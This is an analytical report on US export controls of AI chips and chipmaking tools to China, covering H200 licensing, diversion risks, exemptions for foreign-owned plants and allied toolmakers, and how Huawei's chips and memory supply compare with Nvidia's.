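After delivery, BIS can send an official to check that the chips are where the licence says they should be. In China it needs the cooperation of the commerce ministry, which arranges the visit and sends its own staff along, so the buyer knows about the check in advance. By a widely cited count, American officials made only about 55 such checks a year in China between 2016 and 2021, for all kinds of goods.

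Since October 2022, BIS has been able to put a buyer on its Unverified List, which makes trade harder, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List. Cooperation improved after this change. The policy works well for confirming that a company exists and has the goods. A visit before the approval would probably have exposed an empty office.

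Chinese military purchase records suggest that even a small diversion of chips could matter. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 97 AI chips in the 2020 purchase records of Chinese military units and defence companies. American companies had designed nearly all of them. The buyers mostly used Chinese intermediaries, few of which were on any American restricted list.

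The 2022 controls did not end such purchases. In January 2024 Reuters found more than 100 tenders in which Chinese state bodies had bought Nvidia's A100, usually a few at a time. The Harbin Institute of Technology, a university on the Entity List, bought six in May 2023. The purchases have continued, as *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang 2026) reported in November.

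The notices are evidence that China's market has plenty of resellers willing to supply restricted customers. They are not evidence that licensed companies break their promises, because none of these buyers got its chips under an H200 licence. If one in a thousand of the approved chips reached those resellers, that would be about 880 chips, far more than most of the tenders asked for. No plausible number of inspections would reliably detect diversion on that scale.

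Large military projects would be harder to hide. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place for weeks, and a company that lent them to the army would have to conceal this from its own staff and customers as well as from BIS. Licence conditions may deter such lending to some extent, because Tencent or Alibaba would risk losing access to all American technology. But the military could rent computing time under another organisation's name, and public notices are unlikely to mention its most sensitive work.

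### Pressure to approve

Conditions also depend on the officials who apply them. Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said that in some cases he told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

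Those departments could have appealed to a higher level, so either they chose not to or they lost. They may have seen little point in appealing because the president publicly favoured the sales. The sources are anonymous, and they described pressure in the months before November, so some of that pressure may concern approvals later than those in the committee's records.

After the records were released, BIS said in response that several agencies consult on its decisions. That is compatible with The Information's account, since officials can consult a department and then ignore its advice. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said the process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". The company told the *Washington Examiner* that its limited shipments were legal and authorised by BIS. AMD said it complies with US export law.

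I find the evidence of weak scrutiny fairly persuasive. BIS approved about 150,000 chips for a company already on the Pentagon's list, and it reportedly cleared an installer whose office a newspaper found empty. The licence conditions still kept newer chips out, and the volume cap would have ruled out most of the quantity requested even if BIS had trusted every buyer. The conditions seem to limit which chips China gets, and how many, better than they limit who uses them.

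Senators discussed trust at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, but spent much of it on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Elizabeth Warren said the main questions included why the government had let Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written statement, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, a standard that a seller can meet by failing to notice what its customers do.

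Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. Huang also told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. But the H200 rule relies on the exporter to vouch for its customers, and on those customers to vouch for theirs. Mollman and Feldman reported that the committee wants to question Lutnick on 17 December about the government's part, and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come voluntarily.

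## Do exemptions for chip factories and their tools weaken the controls?

An AI chip has the same total processing performance (TPP) whoever owns it, so officials can judge it from a data sheet. Chipmaking machines are harder to judge because what they produce depends on the factory around them. An etching machine, which carves patterns into a silicon wafer, can help make chips for washing machines or for AI. The Congressional Research Service calls such tools "node-agnostic", meaning they are not tied to one generation, or node, of chipmaking technology.

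For many tools, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the factory makes. The 2022 rule covered factories that make logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, NAND (the flash memory used for storage) with at least 128 layers of memory cells, or DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Several large factories in China that fit this description belong to South Korean and Taiwanese companies:

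| Owner | City | Product | Share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Xi'an | NAND | About 40% of its NAND |
| SK Hynix | Wuxi | DRAM | About 40% of its DRAM |
| SK Hynix, through its subsidiary Solidigm | Dalian | NAND | All of Solidigm's NAND |
| TSMC | Nanjing | Logic chips at 16 and 28 nanometres | About 3% of its capacity |

The Xi'an and Dalian figures come from 권 (2026), *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*, and the other two are common industry estimates. A factory needs a steady supply of parts and replacement machines, so a strict licence requirement could have slowly shut down a large share of the world's memory production. TSMC had much less at stake.

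### How validated end user status worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the validated end user (VEU) programme in 2007 for foreign companies it trusted with American goods. The first group included SMIC, which BIS later put on the Entity List. The process had five steps:

1. The factory's owner, or a supplier on its behalf, applied to BIS. The application named the site and the goods, explained how the factory would use them and accepted inspections by American officials.
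2. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes other agencies, reviewed it. Approval took a unanimous vote, but a majority could remove a company.
3. BIS published the company's name, its approved sites and the goods it could receive.
4. Suppliers could then ship those goods to those sites without a licence. Goods that BIS controls because of missile technology or crime were never eligible.
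5. Suppliers and factories kept records and reported to BIS, and the committee could narrow or withdraw the approval.

After the October 2022 rule, BIS gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year permissions by letter. In 2023 it expanded the VEU programme so that the two Korean companies could receive most American goods, software and technology for their Chinese plants, but not extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

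### From open-ended status to yearly licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, published on 2 September 2025, removed the Korean plants from the list, effective 31 December. It still listed the Dalian plant under Intel's name, because Intel had sold it to SK Hynix in stages between 2021 and 2025. TSMC's Nanjing plant lost its status on the same day, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

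In its press release *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the change put foreign companies on a par with their competitors, since no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. The practical benefit to American companies is doubtful, because Micron, the Koreans' main American rival in memory, does not make wafers in China. BIS also said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade their technology.

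BIS expected the change to bring 1,000 extra licence applications a year and estimated the burden on companies at 495 hours, based on 29.7 minutes to fill in each form. The estimate leaves out the time officials take to decide, which would matter much more to a factory waiting for a spare part.

In the end, the companies avoided most of this paperwork. In December 2025 the US government gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences to bring tools into China during 2026, as reported in The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC got one too, and its suppliers do not need individual licences, according to a company statement quoted in Cao's *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (2025). An annual licence therefore works much like validated status day to day, but it expires. SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval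 to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025) reported that the Korean companies would have to apply again each year from 2027.

*美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026) reported on 9 December 2026, three weeks before the licences were due to expire, that the government had not yet issued the 2027 licences. The MATCH Act, as it stands in the defence bill, would exempt existing foreign-owned plants from its new restrictions, but they would still need the yearly licence.

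A former senior Commerce official warned that month that one-year permits could gradually leave the Korean companies' plants in China making only older products, according to Edaily's *前 美상무부 관리 "삼성·SK 中공장, 1년 허가에 구형 공장 전락 우려* (2026). A large chipmaking tool can take most of a year to arrive and start running, so a company has to order one without knowing whether it will be allowed to install it.

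The Wuxi plant had already fallen behind in this way. In 2021 American officials objected to SK Hynix's plan to install EUV machines there, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2021). In 2023 the research firm TrendForce said SK Hynix had dropped another upgrade and was making more of its older 21-nanometre memory at Wuxi, the South China Morning Post reported. Korean newspapers reported in January 2024 that the company planned to make newer memory at the plant by sending half-finished wafers to South Korea for the EUV steps and bringing them back.

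### Upgrades in Xi'an and a refusal in Dalian

Despite BIS's stated policy, the Korean-owned plants in China are upgrading. 권 recounts an October 2026 Reuters report that Samsung was moving Xi'an from NAND with about 200 layers to a 286-layer design. Samsung's target was 5,000 wafers a month by December 2026 and 40,000 a month by December 2027. SK Hynix was moving Dalian from 192 layers to at least 240, and already had approval to make up to 240. Both companies confirmed that upgrades were under way and said they were in close contact with the US government. Reuters could not establish which tools the government had licensed.

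Samsung said it was not adding capacity, which may be true if capacity is measured in wafers. But 286 layers are 43 per cent more than 200, so each wafer can hold far more data, although taller stacks take longer to make, which reduces the gain. Memory companies keep their costs down by fitting more data on each wafer, so there is no clear line between running a memory factory and expanding it.

American officials have two main worries about such upgrades. Engineers who learn the newer methods in Xi'an could move to a Chinese company, and Beijing could seize the machines in a crisis. Leaks have helped China's memory makers. In 2025 a Seoul court convicted a former Samsung manager of passing DRAM technology to the Chinese company CXMT, but he had worked in South Korea, so closing the Chinese plants would not have stopped him. The risk of seizure is harder to dismiss, and it grows as more machines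 are installed.

The companies argue that if their plants stand still, Chinese companies will take their customers. The market research firm Omdia estimates that YMTC, China's leading NAND maker, increased its share of the Chinese market from 28 per cent in 2025 to 38.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung's share fell from 36 to 33.5 per cent and SK Hynix's from 20 to 17 per cent. YMTC gained share even though the exemption still let the Korean plants get American tools. Without the tools, the Korean companies would probably have lost more.

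Stricter rules might help the Korean companies in one respect. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reports a view that tighter controls on tools would burden their Chinese plants but also slow their rivals CXMT and YMTC. That depends on whether the exemption for foreign-owned plants remains in place.

BIS has been firmer about new capacity. When SK Hynix asked to install tools in an empty part of the Dalian plant, the Commerce Department held back approval without formally refusing, according to 이 (2026) in *美 상무부, SK하이닉스 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향*. That put at risk Solidigm's plan to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, described in TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). Solidigm also faced a year-end deadline for a tax incentive, Wang (2026) reported in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's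 US$45 billion NAND plan*.

In early December Reuters reported that Solidigm had dropped its plan for new factories in New York, which it had hoped to pay for by producing more in Dalian. Solidigm says only that it is considering various options and has not made a decision. The licence may not have been the only obstacle, since a company seeking one has an incentive to link it to American jobs. Still, Lee (2026) cited the dispute in an opinion article, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, on how much Washington's plans depend on Korean companies.

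Samsung and SK Hynix have kept spending in China despite the uncertainty. They invested 1.5 trillion won (about $1 billion) in their plants there in 2025, according to TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix accelerate expansion in China* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, found that they were raising spending on tools through 2027 even as their access became less certain. They may be buying tools while they still can, which is the opposite of what BIS wanted.

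On this evidence, letting the Korean and Taiwanese plants keep running has done little to weaken the controls. The tools went to named sites that American officials could inspect, and there is no well-known case of a Chinese chip maker getting restricted machines from one of them. Upgrades carry more risk. BIS could handle them better with a published ceiling, such as a maximum number of layers, than with its policy against upgrades, which it does not seem to follow.

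### A Chinese toolmaker on the trusted list

BIS also gave validated status to some Chinese companies. The most surprising was Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai company that makes etching machines and competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research. BIS let AMEC keep this status until December 2024, more than two years after restricting American help for Chinese toolmakers. The Congressional Research Service says this made several sales of dual-use goods to China easier.

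One of AMEC's customers is YMTC, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2022. AMEC's exemption therefore let American suppliers ship approved goods without a licence to a company that was equipping a restricted factory. It is unclear how much this helped AMEC, because the exemption covered only certain goods and nobody has published the value of the sales. But the exemption is hard to defend, because it did not keep any ally's factory running and it helped a company whose success makes the controls less effective.

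The controls have probably helped AMEC more than the exemption did. Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026) cites three people who said Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating AMEC's etching machines for their Chinese plants. Two of them said testing began about two years earlier, when the companies were unsure whether Washington would keep letting them import American tools. Both companies denied testing AMEC's machines for use in China.

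If the sources are right, doubts about an exemption for foreign factories have given a Chinese toolmaker the chance to win two of the world's most demanding customers. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights says Chinese tools can cost 20 to 30 per cent less than comparable foreign ones. Deutsche Bank expected AMEC and three other Chinese toolmakers to take 25 to 30 per cent of China's $28 billion market for wafer-making equipment in 2026, or $7 billion to $8.4 billion.

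### Why Japan and the Netherlands got an exemption

The United States cannot control chipmaking tools alone. The Dutch company ASML makes the best lithography machines, and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam in several other kinds of tool. When BIS restricted American tools in October 2022, ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling theirs. The United States negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for advanced lithography machines that September.

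The Biden administration tightened the rules again in its final weeks, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes. According to Holland & Knight (2024), the December 2024 rule added controls on tools and new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One new version covered foreign-made tools going to 16 Chinese organisations. It could apply even if a machine's only American content was a single chip, and almost every modern machine contains one.

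BIS exempted shipments from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The exemption depends on where the machine ships from, so ASML could ship from the Netherlands under Dutch rules alone, while an American company shipping from its factory in Singapore needed an American licence.

The exemption did little to weaken the controls where the allies' rules matched the American ones, and it avoided a dispute with the two governments whose help the United States needed most. But the rules do not fully match, and the differences help restricted Chinese companies. Japan and the Netherlands mainly restrict particular types of tool, whereas BIS also bases restrictions on the factory and the buyer. An American company may have to turn down a listed Chinese factory's order for an ordinary etching machine, while Tokyo Electron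 can accept it. Dutch and Japanese engineers also mostly do not face the restrictions that American engineers face when servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories.

### Sales before and after the rules

If Chinese factories were stockpiling tools, or replacing American ones with Japanese ones, the accounts of the five largest toolmakers should show signs of it. KLA, the third American company among them, makes machines that inspect chips for faults. This table gives China's approximate share of each company's sales by financial year:

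| Company | Year ends in | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (machines only) | December | 14% | 29% | 41% | 33% |
| Tokyo Electron | March | 28% | 24% | 44% | 42% |
| Applied Materials | October | 28% | 27% | 37% | 30% |
| Lam Research | June | 31% | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | June | 29% | 27% | 43% | 33% |

The American companies' shares fell slightly in the year after the October 2022 rule and then rose sharply. The House select committee on China calculated that the five companies together sold about $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. These totals include sales to the Korean and Taiwanese plants.

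ASML's quarterly figures are the best evidence of stockpiling. China accounted for 8 per cent of its machine sales in the first quarter of 2023 and 46 per cent in the third, when the Dutch licence requirement began. The share reached 49 per cent in the first half of 2024 and dropped to 27 per cent in the last quarter of that year. Chinese buyers had months of warning, because the Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders while other customers postponed theirs. Both explanations are probably true, since a delayed order is more urgent when the buyer may soon lose the right to collect it.

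The Congressional Research Service notes that slow rule-making can give buyers advance notice of new controls, and that the temporary general licences BIS issues afterwards give them more time to buy. In Applied Materials' 2025 financial year, which began just before the December 2024 rule, its Chinese sales fell from about $10.1 billion to $8.5 billion. The company had expected new export restrictions to cost it about $400 million that year, so most of the fall probably had other causes, such as customers already having enough machines.

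The evidence for switching between suppliers is weaker. ASML's rise after 2022 did not take sales from the American companies, because none of them makes competing lithography machines. Tokyo Electron is a better test. Its share rose by 20 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, compared with 16 at Lam and KLA and 10 at Applied Materials. That is consistent with some switching to Japanese tools, but the main cause was a boom in Chinese buying that benefited all five companies.

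American customs figures understate American companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China because they leave out tools shipped from the companies' factories in Asia. The Congressional Research Service reports that exports in the customs data fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024. Applied Materials alone earned more than twice the 2024 figure from China, though company revenue also includes services. The customs data therefore don't show that the controls cut sales by more than a third.

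### Finer patterns from older machines

Restricted factories can also make better chips with machines they already have. The finest repeating pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

half-pitch = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor of 0.25 is a physical limit that real factories only approach. ASML's best machines of the older deep ultraviolet type use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres and 0.33:

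Deep ultraviolet: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10 nanometres

A factory can get past the 36-nanometre limit by printing one set of lines and then adding another set in the gaps, which halves the limit to about 18 nanometres. TSMC's first "7-nanometre" process needed a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres, which TSMC achieved without EUV. SMIC used a similar method for the chip in a Huawei phone that went on sale in August 2023.

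Repeated patterning takes more steps and machine time. Each layer also has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and a small error can ruin the chip. BIS used this weakness in October 2023, when it extended its controls to deep ultraviolet machines with an alignment error of 2.4 nanometres or less bound for advanced factories. In December 2024 it added controls on repeated patterning itself. Neither change could recover machines already in China, so the purchases of 2023 and 2024 may matter for years.

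Factories that make older chips can still buy many tools legally, and an exporter cannot easily tell whether a machine will later move to an advanced production line. In December 2024 BIS told exporters to be suspicious if a supposedly less advanced factory was physically connected to an advanced one, for example by a bridge for carrying wafers. Two months earlier, SemiAnalysis had described such a bridge at a SMIC site.

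### CXMT's measurements

CXMT was not on the Entity List when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the controls in September 2025, so it could still buy American equipment openly as long as its factories did not count as advanced. This gave it a strong reason to recalculate its half-pitch, as it reportedly did. Public accounts do not give the exact method it used to get a figure above 18 nanometres, but a DRAM chip contains several repeating patterns with different spacings, so people can disagree about which one to measure.

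BIS's replacement test, the area of a memory cell, is harder to dispute. In the usual DRAM design, a cell covers six times the square of the half-pitch. For a half-pitch of 18 nanometres:

6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres

That is about 0.0019 square micrometres, the limit BIS set in December 2024. In January 2025 BIS raised the limit to 0.0026, which by the same formula is a half-pitch of nearly 21 nanometres. The correction therefore extended the controls to factories that would have passed the original test even if it had been applied honestly.

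For two years, CXMT benefited from a gap in the controls that a badly chosen measurement had created. Nobody had designed the gap to protect an ally, and closing it harmed none of the foreign-owned plants that had validated status at the time. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Commerce Department about CXMT in the following months, but BIS had still not listed the company by September 2025.

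### Buying through affiliates

Until 2025, American suppliers could sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a company on the Entity List unless they knew the goods would end up with the parent or in a restricted use. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS accused some of the companies it listed in September 2025 of supplying controlled tools to SMIC. It also cites experts who say that Huawei made AI chips at factories BIS knew about but had not listed.

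Sellers have used subsidiaries too. Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million to settle a case over machines it had sent to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary.

The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. Their holdings are added together, so a toolmaker is covered if one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 20 per cent. NTD's *US Closing Loophole in Exports to Blacklisted Companies* quotes a statement by Kessler: "For too long, loopholes have enabled exports that undermine American national security".

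Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the same truce. China matched the extension by suspending its export controls on 16 American organisations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

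The rule would require exporters to trace the owners of every Chinese customer, and Chinese ownership records are often incomplete. A listed company could also reduce its stake to 49 per cent and keep control in other ways. A 50 per cent threshold would still catch wholly owned subsidiaries, which are the easiest to set up.

The suspension helps restricted companies more directly than anything BIS has done for Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC. In return, the United States got Chinese restraint in the trade dispute, including over rare earths, rather than better cooperation from allies on chipmaking tools. That restraint may have been worth having, but each short extension also gives listed companies more time to buy through their subsidiaries or reorganise them. The rule will take effect again after 10 January unless BIS extends the suspension.

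## Do American sales slow China's own chip industry?

Huang thinks that American sales take customers from Huawei, while Mast and his allies expect Beijing to support Huawei whatever Washington allows. The two views make different predictions about periods when Chinese companies can buy American chips:

| | If sales create dependence | If China replaces imports regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for Chinese chips | Fall | Stay about the same |
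| China's total computing power | Rises by less than the amount sold | Rises by nearly the full amount |
| Developers | Keep writing for Nvidia's software | Keep adapting their models to Chinese chips |
| Beijing | Lets companies buy what they like | Restricts imports as Chinese chips improve |

### When an American chip displaces a Chinese one

A sale by Nvidia costs Huawei an order only if Huawei could have filled that order. If Chinese and American chips were interchangeable and prices were fixed, then:

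Chinese makers' sales = the smaller of (what they can make) and (total demand − American sales)

Suppose Chinese companies want three million chips and Chinese makers can produce one million. Nvidia could sell two million without taking any sales from Chinese makers, and all two million would add to China's computing power. Each American chip sold beyond that would displace a Chinese one.

In 2026 China seems to have been well short of that point. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that when Huawei presented its plans for its Ascend AI chips in September, it admitted that supply could not keep up. In the same quarter Nvidia sold China probably around 90,000 to 140,000 licensed chips, for $2.4 billion. So Huawei was short of chips to sell even with Nvidia in the market. AsiaOne also reported that Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power while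 Beijing was restricting imports.

This is a small test, though. BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips, and if Nvidia and AMD had delivered them all, some of Huawei's customers might have stopped waiting. Competition can also hurt a company that sells everything it makes, by forcing it to charge less. And a chip maker deciding whether to build a new factory cares about orders several years away, so the prospect of Nvidia's return could discourage it from investing even during a shortage. Beijing can remove much of that risk by blocking imports.

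Market share is a poor measure of whether foreign chips displace Chinese ones. If Chinese makers sell 900,000 chips and foreign makers sell 100,000, the Chinese share is 90 per cent. If foreign sales rise to 900,000, the Chinese share falls to 50 per cent, even though Chinese makers still sell 900,000. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, to gain most from the shift away from Nvidia and AMD. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported a similar expectation in June. Some of that gain in market share would occur even if the two companies' output did not grow, because Nvidia had left.

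### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which puts two pieces of logic silicon in one package. That September Huawei announced that the 950 would follow in 2026, in two versions with different memory, and the 960 at the end of 2027. According to Peddie, Huawei split the 960 into two versions as well a year later and brought the training version forward by three quarters, which would mean early 2027. The table uses Huawei's announced figures, and those for the 960 date from the 2025 plan.

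| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 60,000 | 288 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 960 (planned) | 16,000 | 288 | 9,600 |

Huawei's 910C has about five times the computing speed of Nvidia's H20 but a fifth less memory bandwidth. A Chinese company could therefore sensibly buy both, using the 910C for training and the H20 for generating text. The H20 competed strongly with Huawei's chips for generating text but only weakly for training.

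The H200 has about a third more computing speed than Huawei's 910C and 50% more bandwidth. Huawei's 960 would roughly match the H200's computing speed in 2027 and have twice its bandwidth. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, so Huawei would be about five years behind in computing speed if it can make the 960 in quantity.

The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C it follows. It partly makes up for this by handling short number formats that AI developers increasingly use, so it can be faster in practice than its TPP suggests. The B300's figure is for 4-bit numbers, and its lead over the Ascend chips is smaller for longer numbers.

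Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 system joins 384 of the 910C, and Nvidia's comparable system joins 72 of the B300:

CloudMatrix384: 384 × 12,000 ≈ 4.6 million TPP

72 B300s: 72 × 60,000 ≈ 4.3 million TPP

Huawei's system is slightly ahead in total and has more than twice the memory, but it uses over five times as many chips. It probably also uses a good deal more electricity, because Chinese factories rely on older processes, which produce chips that need more energy per operation. That matters less in China, where power is plentiful, than in most other places.

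The CloudMatrix384 paper that gave the speeds of DeepSeek's H800s also reported Huawei's results with a DeepSeek model. Each Huawei 910C processed up to 6,688 prompt tokens a second and generated 1,943, compared with about 4,030 and 1,850 for each of DeepSeek's chips. The comparison favours Huawei because its figures came from a benchmark, while DeepSeek's came from a live service with uneven traffic. Even so, Chinese chips can run a leading Chinese model at a useful speed once engineers have adapted the software.

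Huang expects that adaptation to give Nvidia its hold on developers. Huawei has its own equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, and a developer who moves to it may have to rewrite and retune the parts of a model that depend most on the hardware. Huawei aims for its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). It has made some progress, since Huawei and Meituan say Chinese chips have already helped to train large models.

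Most of the work of moving a model to new chips only has to be done once. Until a company has done it, a supply of Nvidia chips is a good reason to stay with CUDA, and Huang's argument has some force. Afterwards, the company can use either kind of chip, and a new supply from Nvidia gives Washington much less influence over it. The controls probably made many Chinese companies do this work sooner than they would have chosen to.

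### Yield and memory

Keeping American chips out of China would bring Huawei more orders but would not quickly raise its output, because two physical limits hold production back and neither depends on what Nvidia sells.

One is yield, the share of the chips on a silicon wafer that work. A single serious defect can ruin a chip, so large chips fail more often than small ones. In the simplest model:

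yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

If a chip measures 6 square centimetres and there are 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 55 per cent of the chips work. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, about 17 per cent work, so the factory gets less than a third as many good chips from the same wafers. These defect rates are illustrative, but they show why a factory that has to print each layer in several steps, as China's advanced factories do, can run at full capacity and still produce few AI chips.

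A designer can reduce the loss by making two half-size pieces and packaging them together, as Huawei did with the 910C. At 0.3 defects, about 41 per cent of the smaller pieces work. A designer can also switch off a faulty block and still sell the chip.

The other limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has needed an American licence for export to China since December 2024. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. CXMT leads China's efforts to develop HBM, according to the Congressional Research Service.

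Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that in early December, when Huawei pitched its Ascend 960DT to possible buyers, it asked the buyers to provide the HBM. Huawei probably would not have asked this if it could get enough of the memory itself. It is unclear where a Chinese customer could legally buy it.

Huawei is working on a replacement. Its researchers are due to describe a custom design at an engineering conference in February 2027, with a connection 4,096 bits wide, twice the width of HBM4, the latest standard type. The width matters because:

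bandwidth in GB/s = width in bits × speed of each wire in gigabits a second ÷ 8

Standard HBM4 reaches 2,048 GB/s with each wire carrying 8 gigabits a second. With twice as many wires, Huawei could get the same bandwidth at 4 gigabits a second per wire, which is easier for a less advanced factory to achieve.

The drawback is that Huawei plans to bond five whole wafers on top of one another and cut them up afterwards, so it cannot test each piece of silicon and discard the bad ones before stacking, as manufacturers of ordinary HBM can. If 90 per cent of the pieces on each wafer work, only 59 per cent (0.9⁵) of the finished stacks will have five good layers. If 80 per cent work, the figure falls to 33 per cent. Spare circuits can rescue some of the faulty stacks. The design is also still at the conference-paper stage, a long way from mass production, so it is unlikely to relieve the shortage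 in 2027.

The HBM shortage makes it harder for Huawei to rely on linking many chips together. One system in its 2025 plan links 8,192 of Huawei's 950DT chips, for a total TPP equal to about 1,090 B300s. It needs nearly 1.2 million GB of HBM, almost four times as much as the B300s would. The extra memory is useful for running models, but Huawei has to obtain it while supply is short.

China can make only as many AI chips as its supply of good logic silicon or HBM allows, whichever is scarcer. Stockpiles can hide both limits for a while. Huawei got Ascend silicon from TSMC through other design firms, and Chinese companies could import HBM freely until December 2024. Anything they stored from either source would have raised output in 2025 and perhaps 2026 above what Chinese factories could sustain. A fast rise in those years would therefore be weak evidence that the industry had caught up,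 and a slower rise afterwards would not prove that American competition had hurt it.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese makers had supplied computing power equal to at most roughly 1.3 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s in total, of which about 660,000 had been smuggled in, and the remainder includes legal imports as well as Chinese-made chips. In the first months of 2026, BIS approved chips equivalent to as many as 976,000 H100s. Delivering them would have added a large amount of computing power that Chinese factories could not have matched that year.

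Those approvals would also have eased the memory shortage, but only for the buyers. If the Nvidia chips were all H200s, they carried about 82 million GB of HBM, enough for some 570,000 of Huawei's 950DTs. Tencent could use this memory as part of the Nvidia chips, but because it comes attached to Nvidia's silicon, Huawei mostly could not use it in its own.

### What Beijing did when Washington allowed sales

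After the US government agreed to license the H20 in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. They also effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, which needed no American licence, and kept the H200 out of China until August 2026.

Even then, Beijing approved imports case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. James reported that American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, so Beijing had let in perhaps a tenth of the number Washington would have allowed.

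A tenth is roughly what one would expect if Beijing wanted to help its best AI companies through a shortage without letting Nvidia back into the market. It also let the companies keep the rest outside the mainland, which suggests that it objects more to American chips being in Chinese data centres than to Chinese companies owning them. This is a serious problem for Lutnick's plan to get Chinese developers "addicted". The developers might well have liked the chips, but their government decides how many they can have and can limit the number to prevent dependence.

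The usual reply is that years of American controls caused this policy. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the controls limited China's access in the short term but also made its push for self-sufficiency more unified and urgent. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), three other CSIS writers, including William Reinsch, warned in October 2024 that Chinese companies were responding by "designing out" American parts.

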